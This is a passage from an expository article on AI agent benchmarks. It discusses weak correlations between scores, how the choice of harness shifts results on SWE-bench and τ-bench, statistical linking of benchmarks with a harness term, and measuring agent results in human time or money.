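These results probably exaggerate the disagreement. Scores that are almost equal can't correlate strongly with anything, and a sample that included weaker models would probably show a stronger correlation. The MMLU scores also came from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, while the SWE-bench scores came from the finished versions. Some of the 30 points may reflect differences in that later training. The comparison still shows that MMLU is of little use for choosing an agent from among strong models.

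Agent benchmarks can also disagree with one another. Rankings from the four safety benchmarks agreed no better than chance, so a single ability score for safety would be misleading, even if one works reasonably well for general capability.

A low correlation can also come from faulty measurement. In Liu's audit of HAL, nine models attempted τ-bench's airline tasks with each of two harnesses. The rank correlation between the two sets of published scores is about 0.60, but it rises to about 0.86 when the runs that never reached the grader are graded. Both figures are imprecise with only nine models, but they suggest that an apparent difference in skills can be partly due to a software fault. A statistical model could not detect this from the original scores.

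One ability score isn't sufficient for every purpose, even when scores correlate strongly. Claude 2, for example, had a high overall score on AgentBench but failed completely at web browsing.

### Different harnesses and missing links

Linking treats a model's results on two benchmarks as evidence of one ability, but the model may have had a good harness on one and a poor one on the other. Epoch AI found that changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. Scores can even depend on the programming interface used to reach the model. The developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

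An error of this size in a linking model's score also affects models without that error. In the invented example, if a better harness raises model A's score on benchmark 2 from 12 to 27 per cent, the benchmark's difficulty stays at 2 but its estimated slope falls from 2 to 1. The estimated ability of another model, tested only on benchmark 2 and scoring 88 per cent, would then rise from 3 to 4. With dozens of linking models, a single error would matter much less, but errors that affect most models on a benchmark in the same way would remain.

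One way to separate the model from the harness is to add a term H for the harness:

score = σ(α_b (C_m + H − D_b))

To estimate H, evaluators need results from several models, each run with more than one harness. The formula assumes that a good harness helps every model equally, which HAL's results on Online Mind2Web contradict. Evaluators could instead estimate a separate ability for each pair of model and harness, but this requires many more runs.

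METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable harness for each model, instead of running every model in the same one. Its horizons therefore compare complete agents rather than models alone. If METR finds a particularly good harness for one model, that model's horizon will be longer, and the chart can't show how much the harness contributed.

Linking also fails if too few models connect the benchmarks. If no model had taken both tests in the example, D's 50 per cent could represent more or less ability than C's score. Agents have less of this overlap than the number of published scores suggests, because few of HAL's benchmarks already had results for several of HAL's models run with the same harness.

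Evaluators can connect benchmarks that lack shared results by running the same agents on both. Dong and colleagues did this with the two halves of ALE-Bench, rerunning three reference agents. The halves had the same kind of task and the same scoring method, though. Connecting a customer service benchmark to a software repair benchmark would probably take more agents, because some agents are better at one kind of task and some at the other.

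### Time and money as natural units

The objection that benchmark scores have no natural unit applies beyond Epoch AI's index. A student who gets six out of ten questions right is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than one who gets four. Similarly, raising an agent's score from 40 to 60 per cent may take more or less progress than raising it from 60 to 80, depending on how many easy and hard tasks the benchmark contains.

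Measuring results in time or money seems to avoid this problem, because an hour is the same length on every benchmark, ten hours are twice as long as five, and zero has a clear meaning. This argument is convincing when the user cares about the hours or dollars themselves. For example, a company that wants to know how much paid work an agent can take over can add up the hours and compare the totals.

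Human time is less convincing as a measure of an agent's ability. Hours are a real unit, but they measure people's effort. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that equal increases in human time need not mean equal increases in difficulty for an agent. The values also depend on which people METR timed and how well they knew the work.

Measuring results in money has a similar weakness, because prices depend on wages and demand as well as difficulty. But it can show differences that are not visible in a success rate. If a benchmark has nine jobs worth $10 each and one worth $910, an agent that completes only the nine small jobs has a success rate of 90 per cent but earns 9 per cent of the money.

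Prices can also distinguish a harmful mistake from an omission. In the shop example, suppose each of the customer's four goals is worth $1 to the shop, and a parcel sent to the wrong postcode costs $15 to replace. Two agents each meet three of the four goals and earn $3. The one that entered the wrong postcode also loses $15, for a total of −$12, while the one that left the address alone and said so keeps its $3. The ranking reflects what matters to this shop, but another shop could set different prices and get different totals from the same runs.
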